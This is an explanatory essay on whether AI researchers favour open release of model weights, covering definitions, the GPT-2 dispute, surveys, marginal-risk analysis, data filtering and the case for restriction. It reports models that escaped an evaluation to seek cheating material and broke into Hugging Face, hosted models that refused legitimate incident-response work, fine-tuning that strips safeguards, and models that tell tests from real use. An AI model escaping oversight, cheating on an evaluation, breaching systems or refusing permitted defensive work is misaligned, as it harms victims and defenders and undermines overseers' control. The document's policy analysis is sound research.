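# Do AI researchers favour open release? Evidence from the open-source community, surveys and practice

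## What open release means and how opinion on it is measured

In artificial intelligence, open release means publishing a trained model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The practice came from open-source software and was ordinary in AI research through the 2010s, when companies as well as universities put models online alongside the papers that described them. Paris, Guo and Moon (2025), in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, date the shift away from this practice to around 2020. By then models had become large and capable, and some developers published everything, some published a part, and others kept their models on their own servers and sold access. AI researchers still disagree about which of these is right for the most capable models. It is hard to measure how many hold each view, because "open" covers several practices and a person may favour one while opposing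 another.

### The parts of a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes its parts. The architecture is the code that specifies the network's layers and how they connect. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network does with an input, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. Training code makes these adjustments using the training data, and inference code runs the trained network.

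A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest. With only a research paper, outsiders can learn the method and try to repeat it. With the training code and data, they can repeat it if they can pay for the computing, for which Seger and colleagues give an estimate of $10 million to $100 million for the leading models of 2023. Most of the debate over open release is about weights, because outsiders who have the weights and architecture can use the model without that expense. They can run it at once, since inference code is easy to write, and they can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of their own choosing.

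Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and code are public, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already made. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and other people reach the model, if at all, through a service that the developer can shut down. Structured access means giving outsiders controlled use without handing over the weights, for instance through an interface where the developer can filter requests and inspect customers' fine-tuning data. Auditors and researchers may get deeper access than paying customers. In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps and looks for harm in between.

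There are many levels of access between fully open and fully closed. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about catastrophic risk, made this point in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*.

### The dispute over "open source"

The meaning of "open-source AI" is contested. For software, "open source" has had a fixed meaning since 1998: everyone gets the source code and may use, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. This fits neural networks badly because their weights are learned in training rather than written by hand. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, published a separate one for AI. Under this definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the parameters (the weights and other learned settings), the complete code for training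 and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The training data need not all be public. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, requires developers to share data they may legally pass on, say where to find data that is only viewable or on sale, and describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records. Volunteers who tested existing models against the definition passed Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, although anyone can download the weights of both.

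Critics think this definition is too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that training data is a neural network's source code, since it is how the model gets programmed, and that a definition which lets developers withhold it makes no sense. He accuses the industry of wanting both secrecy and the open-source label. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that without the data the public cannot reproduce the scientific process that made the system. The Open Source Initiative replies that nobody programs a network in the ordinary sense, that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its original data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Both sides seem right, but about different uses. Developers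 can fine-tune a model with only its weights, but they need the data to trace a bias to its origin or repeat the training.

A year later, neither side had changed its position much. FOSS Force (2025) returned to two early critics, Amanda Brock of the advocacy group OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software. Perens said that most AI vendors had not accepted the Initiative's authority, and Brock said that her organisation avoids the phrase "open source AI" where possible. Explanations for the public add to the confusion. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, describes the training data as a key element of the Initiative's definition, which makes the definition sound stricter than it is. In 223 newspaper articles from the United States, France and China, Paris and colleagues found inaccurate terms and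 a tendency to treat openness as all or nothing. If a questionnaire asks about "open-source AI" without defining it, one respondent may think of a file of weights and another of everything needed to build the model.

### Four questions in one word

Fixing the terms does not finish the job, because a question about openness can concern at least four different decisions:

- Should researchers publish their findings and methods?
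- Should developers normally share the weights of the models they train?
- Should they share the weights of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time?
- Should the law forbid people to share some weights?

If a researcher accepts the argument of Seger and colleagues, her answer to whether she supports open AI will depend on which decision comes to mind. She publishes her papers and supports sharing weights as a rule, because open-sourcing has so far brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI development. But she would not publish the weights of a frontier model that could help non-experts obtain a biological weapon, at least until society had better defences. She could either support or oppose legal enforcement. Seger and colleagues want governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines when the stakes are high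 enough, but someone equally worried about weapons might not trust a government with that power.

The models that the word "frontier" refers to also keep changing. Seger and colleagues avoid the word because a model can fall behind the frontier and remain dangerous. Somebody who wanted the leading language model published in early 2019 was talking about GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, so that opinion is poor evidence of what the same person would want for a model of 2026.

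### GPT-2 and the first big dispute

GPT-2 also made release a matter of open dispute within the field. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code out of concern that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

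Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the next day that academics in language processing had reacted mostly badly, seeing the model as nothing special and the secrecy as a bid for publicity. A retrospective on 2019 published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly said that many machine learning researchers complained about hype and about work they could not replicate, while people in AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to develop norms. Both accounts are observers' impressions and are not based on a count of opinions.

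Howard also estimated that withholding GPT-2 would give the field a couple of months to prepare. The model had about ten times the parameters of its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so he reckoned that eighty could train it in a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, at $7.34 an hour for each server of eight, or perhaps double that with trial and error. Small organisations could not afford this, but a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign, which he thought the most likely abuser, easily could. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

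In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as had happened with Photoshop. He also argued that OpenAI's example might end a culture of sharing that had served the field well. He made an exception for sufficiently dangerous technologies of physical destruction, which he thought should never be easy to obtain. The magazine also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defending OpenAI's decision to withhold it. The EFF, a digital rights group, asked OpenAI to give the full model to academics, a middle course between release and secrecy that people in the debate tended to overlook.

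In May OpenAI began calling its approach "staged release" and publishing larger versions. By its later parameter counts, it released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. One factor in its decision to release the May version was how many people could already train a similar model. This is an early form of the argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do.

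By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some researchers had come to share its caution. Hugging Face, a company that builds language tools, and a team from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington each withheld a large model of their own. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking with OpenAI and others. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, recreated an open version. MIT Technology Review reported his view that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

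When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. Nine months without visible harm did not settle the argument, because a critic of the delay could take them as proof that the fear was unfounded, and a defender could answer that a short delay had done little damage.

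### Three populations that overlap

The people who argued about GPT-2 came from three groups. Members of the open-source AI research community build and publish open models, datasets and tools, and they include volunteers with no research post. Academic researchers work in universities, where publication norms are strong. Industry researchers work for companies, some of which publish weights while others sell access to closed models.

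Many people work in both academia and industry. Joelle Pineau, a guest on a podcast from the Canadian institute Amii, is a professor at McGill University and chief AI officer at the company Cohere. She previously led Meta's fundamental AI research and the release of its Llama model. *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (Charrington, 2019), a panel discussion of GPT-2, lists Anima Anandkumar under both Nvidia and Caltech. A questionnaire that allows only one affiliation has to count such people as either academic or industry, so any comparison of the two groups depends partly on that choice.

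Advocates of open-source software are another distinct group. Kühn, Perens and Brock, who come from that movement, attacked the Initiative's definition. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reported that EleutherAI, which trains open models, endorsed it. A poll of software developers is therefore weak evidence of what people who build open AI think.

### Surveys, signatures and practice

A survey can estimate what share of a group holds a view because it puts the same question to many people, including those who have never stated their view publicly. Its accuracy depends first on the sampling frame, the list from which people are invited. For AI researchers, an obvious frame is the author lists of large conferences. This includes professors and company scientists who publish, but leaves out engineers whose employers forbid publication and volunteers who release models without writing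 papers.

The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, also matters. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a questionnaire, 150 reply, and 105 of those, or 70%, favour publishing weights. The usual margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, but it assumes the 150 are a random sample. If the surveyors know nothing about the 850 who didn't reply, the true share on their list could be anything from 10.5% (all 850 opposed) to 95.5% (all 850 in favour). Either extreme is unlikely, but people with strong feelings about openness may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and sending more invitations does not correct this self-selection.

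Wording also affects the answers. People tend to agree with statements regardless of content, so asking whether they agree that AI models should be open will probably draw more support for openness than asking them to choose between two described policies. Surveyors can check for this by giving half the respondents the opposite statement.

A signature on an open letter is good evidence of what the signer thinks, though they may not agree with every paragraph. It is weak evidence about a whole profession, because nobody knows how many people declined to sign or never saw the letter. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* discusses a 2026 letter in favour of open weights signed by some of Silicon Valley's biggest firms. Those signatures show the firms' position, but their researchers may disagree.

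What people publish or hold back deserves some weight as evidence of their views, because it takes more commitment than answering a survey. But it reflects their circumstances as well as their beliefs. A company scientist may favour release but lack permission, and a university group may publish everything because its models are too small to worry anyone. Practice can also differ from stated intention. Leahy would have counted as favouring release in a survey taken on the day of his announcement, but as opposing it in a tally of published models.

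## The case for open release and the limits its supporters accept

In July 2020 Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private the year before, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, in the open. The group began as a server on the chat platform Discord. By early 2022 it had published a large collection of training text called the Pile and several language models. The last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was for a time the largest open-source language model.

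In a blog post explaining why it released a large language model, EleutherAI pointed out that well-funded developers already had such models. It listed six and added that these were only the publicly known ones. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage from large language models. It concluded that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was "futile" and that the best course was to help society as a whole to study and use it.

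This argument holds only if the most dangerous actors can train their own model. That was plausible for the threat people had in mind with GPT-2, a government running a disinformation campaign. It is much less plausible when the threat is someone with little money or skill who could cause the harm only with a capable model.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a longer and more cautious case. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses, and the paper calls one open if its weights are widely available. Its 25 authors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, as well as staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla AI, Meta and the Open Source Initiative, who did not speak for their employers. The paper starts from five properties of open models: more people can get them, users can alter them more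 freely, users can run them on their own machines, developers cannot take them back, and developers cannot easily see what people do with them. The benefits and the risks both come from these properties, so a developer cannot remove the risks without losing some of the benefits.

### Access for science

Much AI research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who use a model through a service see only its outputs, but those studying how it reaches its answers, or how an attacker could break it, need to examine its internals. In a statement for EleutherAI on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Stella Biderman wrote that the group's founders felt in 2020 that the decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models.

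Reproducibility is a second reason. Other scientists have to run the same model to check a published result, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire the models they sell access to. Safety measures on a closed service can also block legitimate research. One team simulating human behaviour online, including toxic speech, needed an unfiltered model because most closed models would have suppressed the output it was studying.

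But not all of this research can be done with weights alone. Researchers need to know what was in the training data to trace biases and to interpret test scores, since a model may do well on questions it was trained on. Kapoor and colleagues note that most open models do not come with access to this data. The scientific case is therefore stronger for models such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo, whose developers also publish data and code, than for models released as weights alone.

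The scientific argument also supports sharing weights in general more strongly than it supports sharing the weights of frontier models. Scientists can answer many questions with models far behind the frontier, though a finding from a small model may not hold for a large one. Structured access could meet some of the remaining need, but researchers would have to ask permission and could lose access if the developer withdrew the model.

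### Outside scrutiny and the comparison with software

Outsiders who have a model's weights can look for faults that the developer missed or did not want to find. Kapoor and colleagues cite the history of digital technology, in which outsiders, including people from the groups most harmed, found problems that developers had overlooked. In 2024 the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, asked for comments on open weights. EleutherAI replied, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, that people close to where a model will be used can study its internal behaviour and examine its training data for signs that it is unsafe for that use. MLCommons, an industry body whose safety working group includes both open and closed developers, told the agency that the whole ecosystem can be safe only if developers remain able to release weights.

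Supporters of open release often argue from the record of open-source software. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* bases its account of the benefits of open models on what open-source software development has achieved. In open-source software, a volunteer can find a fault in the code and propose a correction, and if the maintainers accept it, everyone gets it in the next version. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank CNAS, accepted that open-weight models bring some of the benefits of open-source software but saw important differences between the two.

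Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, explain why the open-source process may not carry over to models. People can read code and argue about a single line, but they cannot read weights this way, and no weight records a choice that somebody made. Retraining is expensive, so developers usually release a model once and later replace it instead of repairing it.

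The three researchers then looked for software-style communities on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They collected 1,122,334 models posted between May 2022 and December 2024, along with every comment and proposed change. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed changes. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people, who tended to propose changes to the documentation more than to the model itself. Among models with at least ten contributors, those with the largest communities declined most steeply, whereas popular software projects tend to last longer. They write that a software project would need a hostile breakaway every 50 days to match this pattern.

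One reply is that the study measured maintenance, while the argument for open release is about inspection. Somebody who publishes a paper on a model's bias leaves no trace in the model's comment section. Total comments were also 769% higher in the study's last three months than in its first three, which shows that people move on to newer models rather than simply leaving. A few projects do work like open-source software. Outsiders made substantial technical contributions to Geneformer, a genetics model whose maintainer publishes it without restrictions on use.

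This reply seems right about finding faults but weaker on fixing them. A developer can publish a better model, but nobody can make people stop using the old one. The same is true of unpatched software, but a patch usually costs much less than a new training run. Publishing weights also doesn't ensure that anyone will examine them, as Kapoor and colleagues concede. The comparison with software is therefore strongest for models released with their data and training code, which people can use to train a corrected version if they can afford to.

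### Competition and the dispersal of power

The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say and do for every user. Kapoor and colleagues think this matters more as people come to get the information they need through such models, much as they already do through social media platforms. A hospital or newspaper that has the weights can set different rules. It can also keep its data on its own machines, which is why EleutherAI's comments to the NTIA mention medicine, government benefits and personal finance.

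Open release also saves companies money. Meta spent 3.3 million hours of graphics-processor time training its Llama 2 models, which would have cost about $6 million at the February 2024 cloud price of $1.80 an hour. Companies that build on published weights avoid this cost, so more of them can compete in selling applications. Kapoor and colleagues also expect more variety. If thousands of products depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way, as happened when the Meltdown and Spectre flaws were found in widely used processors.

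How far open weights disperse power is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they will reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing, and say that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. Open developers also lack the records of user behaviour that closed developers use to improve their products. Choksi and colleagues cite earlier research in which fewer than 1% of models on Hugging Face accounted for most downloads and likes, with large companies prominent among their publishers. A few firms that give their models away may still shape what everyone else builds, although users who dislike what such a firm does next can keep the old copy.

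### Defenders who run their own models

The fourth argument was fairly abstract until July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. To work out what it had done, the security team wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

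The team first tried frontier models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. With it, the team finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company.

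Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model drew more attention than the break-in. Fortune later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. By then OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its own models had carried out the break-in, after getting onto the internet during an evaluation and looking for material to cheat with. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face had begun its forensic work with open-source models before the two companies made contact.

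Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, drew a general lesson. "Defenders need the same capabilities" as attackers, he said, according to ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), and open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone. The argument goes like this:

- Attackers ignore usage policies, and can use stolen, tricked or unrestricted models.
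- A provider often cannot tell defensive security work from an attack, so its safeguards stop some of both.
- Honest defenders are left with the refusal, unless they have a capable model that nobody else can switch off.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third leaves room for another remedy. Providers could vet defenders in advance and lift the safeguards for them. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US* reported that OpenAI put Hugging Face into such a trusted-access programme after the attack. It also quoted an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who wanted providers to control who gets which capabilities rather than drop their safeguards. Access before the attack would have solved the refusals, but it would not have kept the data inside the company. A small organisation may also not pass the vetting or know that it needs to apply, though it may equally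 lack the machines and skill to run a large open model.

The incident is good evidence that an open-weight model can help a defender when closed ones fail. But it is a single case, and the main account comes from a company whose business depends on open models. It is also weak evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, since the attack came from a closed developer's models and anyone planning another can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face was more careful than some of its admirers. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have their own model vetted and ready before an attack.

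### Marginal risk, step by step

Supporters of openness need some way to say when a release is too dangerous. The method most often associated with them is the marginal risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The baseline can be closed models or older technology such as web search. The authors worked through one example from cybersecurity, the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically:

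1. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Next comes the risk that exists without open models. It was already considerable. An attacker needs one flaw while a defender has to cover them all, and attackers have long had automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.
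3. The analyst then lists existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, build protection in layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Only now does the analyst look for evidence of added risk from open models. In February 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably spot such use, since looking for flaws is often legitimate.
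5. The analyst asks how easily society could defend against whatever risk is new. Language models had already extended the reach of one popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. In this case defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence.

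The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion is more than two years old, and the assumptions in the sixth step may no longer hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws, and Hugging Face's defenders could not use the leading hosted models for much of their work. Neither fact shows that open models add much risk, but both give reason to question the assumptions, and an analyst would have to repeat the steps for today's models.

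The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, easily get round its safeguards and run it on a phone. Such images had already harmed people, and they saw no easy defence. They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but favoured a crackdown on versions made to produce these images.

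This is a demanding standard of evidence. Somebody has to compare what people achieve with the model and without it, and then consider whether a lack of information was what held them back. Showing that an open model can describe a dangerous virus is not enough, because the same information may be on the internet. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its six steps and found six incomplete. It added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but cannot by itself show an increased risk.

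### Whether the evidence comes too late

Critics accept that comparisons matter but object that the evidence would come too late. The fourth step calls for evidence of added risk, but a capability that no earlier model had can't yet have a record of misuse. By the time a record exists, people will have copied the weights.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on extreme risks from AI, wrote in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that the models of early 2024 probably could not cause a catastrophe. It worried about later models because no reliable method exists to predict a model's capabilities before training or to rule out unexpected capabilities afterwards. MIRI therefore wanted to set a precedent that developers release weights only if they can be confident that no catastrophe will follow.

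The two sides disagree mostly about who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues want more research first, and would have governments consider further measures if it shows a significant marginal risk. MIRI wants the developer to show that a model is safe first. When a harm is limited and society can adapt to it, waiting for evidence is fairly safe, and restricting too early gives up real benefits. But waiting looks reckless if a single misuse could kill millions. Kapoor and colleagues don't really address that concern, since they leave AI takeover scenarios out of their analysis and admit that their framework cannot cover unforeseen risks. They also say the framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh the benefits against the risk.

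Choosing a baseline is also difficult. If an analyst compares each new model with those already public, every release in a series can look like a small addition while the total grows large. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point avoids this, but it attributes to a new model what people could already do without it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also recommends comparing an open model with existing tools and closed models, and says most evaluations fail to do so systematically. But it treats the result at release as provisional, because users may later fine-tune away a model's safeguards and because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. It therefore proposes predefined triggers for further evaluation. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing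 before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards. This answers part of the critics' objection, though developers cannot withdraw the model if monitoring reveals harm.

### Licences and gates

Many people who publish models put conditions on them. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, released it under a "responsible AI licence", which lets anyone download the model but forbids certain uses. The developers of the image model Stable Diffusion and the code model StarCoder2 also set limits on use. Choksi and colleagues call a model "process open" if outsiders have what they need to reproduce it, and "use open" if outsiders may do what they like with it. Among the models with the most sustained communities on Hugging Face, they classed five as process open but restricted in use, and only Geneformer as open in both ways.

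Gated access is a stronger measure, at least in principle. Before downloading Meta's Llama 3 from Hugging Face, a user had to accept several sets of terms, provide personal information and wait for approval. Some of Meta's conditions concerned business more than safety. The licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and forbade anyone to train other models on Llama's output. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute set no such limits on Pythia and OLMo.

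These measures probably do little to stop a determined abuser. In discussion threads on Llama 3, people whom Meta had turned down got directions to copies that others had uploaded. Kapoor and colleagues say that malicious users can easily ignore licence restrictions, and some critics regard such terms as theatre that protects the publisher from liability. The measures are more useful as evidence of opinion. A developer who forbids harmful uses accepts that some uses are wrong, and many such developers still publish their weights. In a survey that offered only "open" and "closed", the people behind BLOOM would presumably have had to choose "open", with no way to record their reservations.

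### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this for biological weapons. Developers usually add safeguards late, by training a finished model to refuse certain requests or by trying to suppress what it knows. Anyone with the weights can typically undo these safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The researchers expected a model that had never learned the material to be harder to corrupt.

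The researchers began with 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats and had a language model extract key terms from them. A program then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to raise concern and were kept. In the stricter version of the method, the researchers discarded the rest. In the milder version, they used a second, smaller model to check flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

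The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They measured dangerous knowledge with questions from a public test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on that test, so they removed questions that models could guess without reading them. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

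On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities were not noticeably worse. The researchers then imitated a malicious user by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best late safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the late safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Teaching the models false biology as well brought no clear improvement.

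A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Adding one of the late safeguards helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers admit that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred can usually run more, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to collect good material, as the test and its documents cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were small and answered only test questions, so the result may not hold for a frontier model that can work out what it was never taught. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, since other teams that filtered out toxic text did not get reliably safer models.

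Filtering appeals to supporters of openness because the developer can still publish the weights and let users study and change them. It fits less well with the demand for open data, since a full account of what the developer removed would show an attacker what to put back. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining text as a precaution.

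## The case for restricting the most capable models

People who want to restrict open release usually accept most of the benefits that its supporters claim. Seger and colleagues gave an early full statement of the case in 2023, and later versions have much the same structure:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. People who hold the weights can remove a model's safeguards.
3. The developer cannot see what those people do with the model.
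4. Some models could help someone cause mass harm.
5. Developers should therefore publish the weights of a highly capable model only when they have evidence that doing so is safe.

The first three premises apply to nearly every open-weight model, including harmless ones. The fourth limits the conclusion to a small number of models, and most of the disagreement is about which ones.

### Published weights are permanent

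A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for every user at once. If the weights are public, the developer can only offer a corrected version, and Seger and colleagues point out that anyone exploiting the fault has a reason to keep the old one. A developer can also open a closed model later, but cannot withdraw published weights. This is an argument for waiting when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, since a mistaken decision to withhold it can be reversed after some months of lost benefit. Seger and colleagues therefore say that some models should not be open "at least not initially", and expect that some will become safe to publish as society's defences improve.

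Supporters of openness accept that release is irreversible, but they also see this as an advantage. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or shut down a model that people run themselves.

Waiting can also last much longer than its advocates suggest. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months, but it had not published the weights of a later language model when *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviewed developers' practices in July 2025. It released one, gpt-oss, the following month. A developer that sells access to a closed model has little reason to check whether the model has become safe to publish, unless a rule or a competitor forces it to.

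### Removing the safeguards

A closed model usually has several layers of protection. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, runs separate programs that check requests and answers, and can close suspicious accounts. Only the training is part of the model's weights. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the checking programs, even if those are published too. Users can also undo the refusals with further training, sometimes by accident.

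Most people lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but they may not need it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026, divides possible abusers into four groups, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. A developer therefore has to consider what the most skilled person willing to share an altered copy could do.

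One reply is that closed models have weak safeguards too. Özcan and colleagues, who favour restrictions, concede that people still find prompts that get round the refusals of heavily protected closed models. The framework adds that customers can sometimes override a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service its developer sells. But the developer of a closed model, unlike the developer of an open one, can repair the weakness and shut out the customer. This limits how long someone can abuse the model, though it may not help if the abuser needed only one useful answer.

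Another reply is that this premise may not stay true. The filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer can leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model. Other researchers are trying to confine dangerous capabilities during training to separate modules that the developer could withhold, but so far they have shown this only at small scale. The framework also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, which describes work on tamper-resistant safeguards as promising but hard to make robust. The premise holds for most models now, but a rule based on it should allow for that to change.

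### Losing sight of the users

The developer of a closed model can look for patterns of abuse in its customers' requests and sometimes trace an incident to an account. A developer can do neither when users run the model on their own machines. The framework adds that a closed service can put hidden marks in the text or images it generates to help others recognise them as artificial, whereas someone running their own copy can turn the marking off.

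Many users want an open model because the developer cannot monitor how they use it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists regulated work, authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data among the legitimate professional uses of open models. Developers of closed models also see less than the argument implies, because they see requests but often not what a customer's product does with the answers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though their weights were closed.

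Some oversight remains after open release. The largest open models need so much computing power that many users have to rent it or use a hosting company, and those companies can check customers' identities and watch for abuse. The framework treats such companies, together with sites where people download models, as the main remaining points of control. But someone with enough hardware can avoid them, and people who upload altered copies do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use. Hosting companies can therefore replace some of the monitoring, but mostly of people who make little effort to avoid it.

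### Whether a model could help cause mass harm

Seger and colleagues are concerned with extreme risks, which they define as "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions". Their examples include biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They wrote in 2023 that existing models arguably could not yet cause the worst of these harms, but that early signs of dangerous capabilities were appearing.

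Some researchers who favour restricting the most capable models accept that openness has helped defenders more than attackers in ordinary software, but expect the balance to shift for these models. Attackers who have the weights can remove safeguards and add dangerous capabilities, and can learn of more ways to do harm than they would have found alone. Defenders need time and money to study a model's weaknesses, and often have no simple fix.

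Whether a capable model helps defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of attack. The maker of a web browser can send a correction to most users within days, so a tool that finds flaws may help the maker more than the attacker. Power stations and waterworks often run old software that their operators cannot easily update, so the same tool may favour the attacker for years. Biology looks worse, because a pathogen can spread while people are still developing a vaccine. One version of the case for restriction is therefore that developers should share a technology widely if it mostly helps defence, and keep it from the public if it mostly helps attack and could cause a catastrophe.

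Supporters of openness reply that marginal risk is what matters. Özcan and colleagues compare two relevant reports on biological weapons. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert level in biology. The US National Academies of Sciences studied specialised biological design tools and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. Both agreed that making a biological weapon with AI still took considerable expertise. But the comparison dates from July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

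The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. Its safeguards did not block the work, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them. This is a danger to small companies but well short of mass harm.

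The fourth premise is therefore the weakest for the open models of 2026, but also the most likely to become true as models improve. A person could oppose restrictions on every model published so far and still want rules in place for the next few models.

### Bans and conditions

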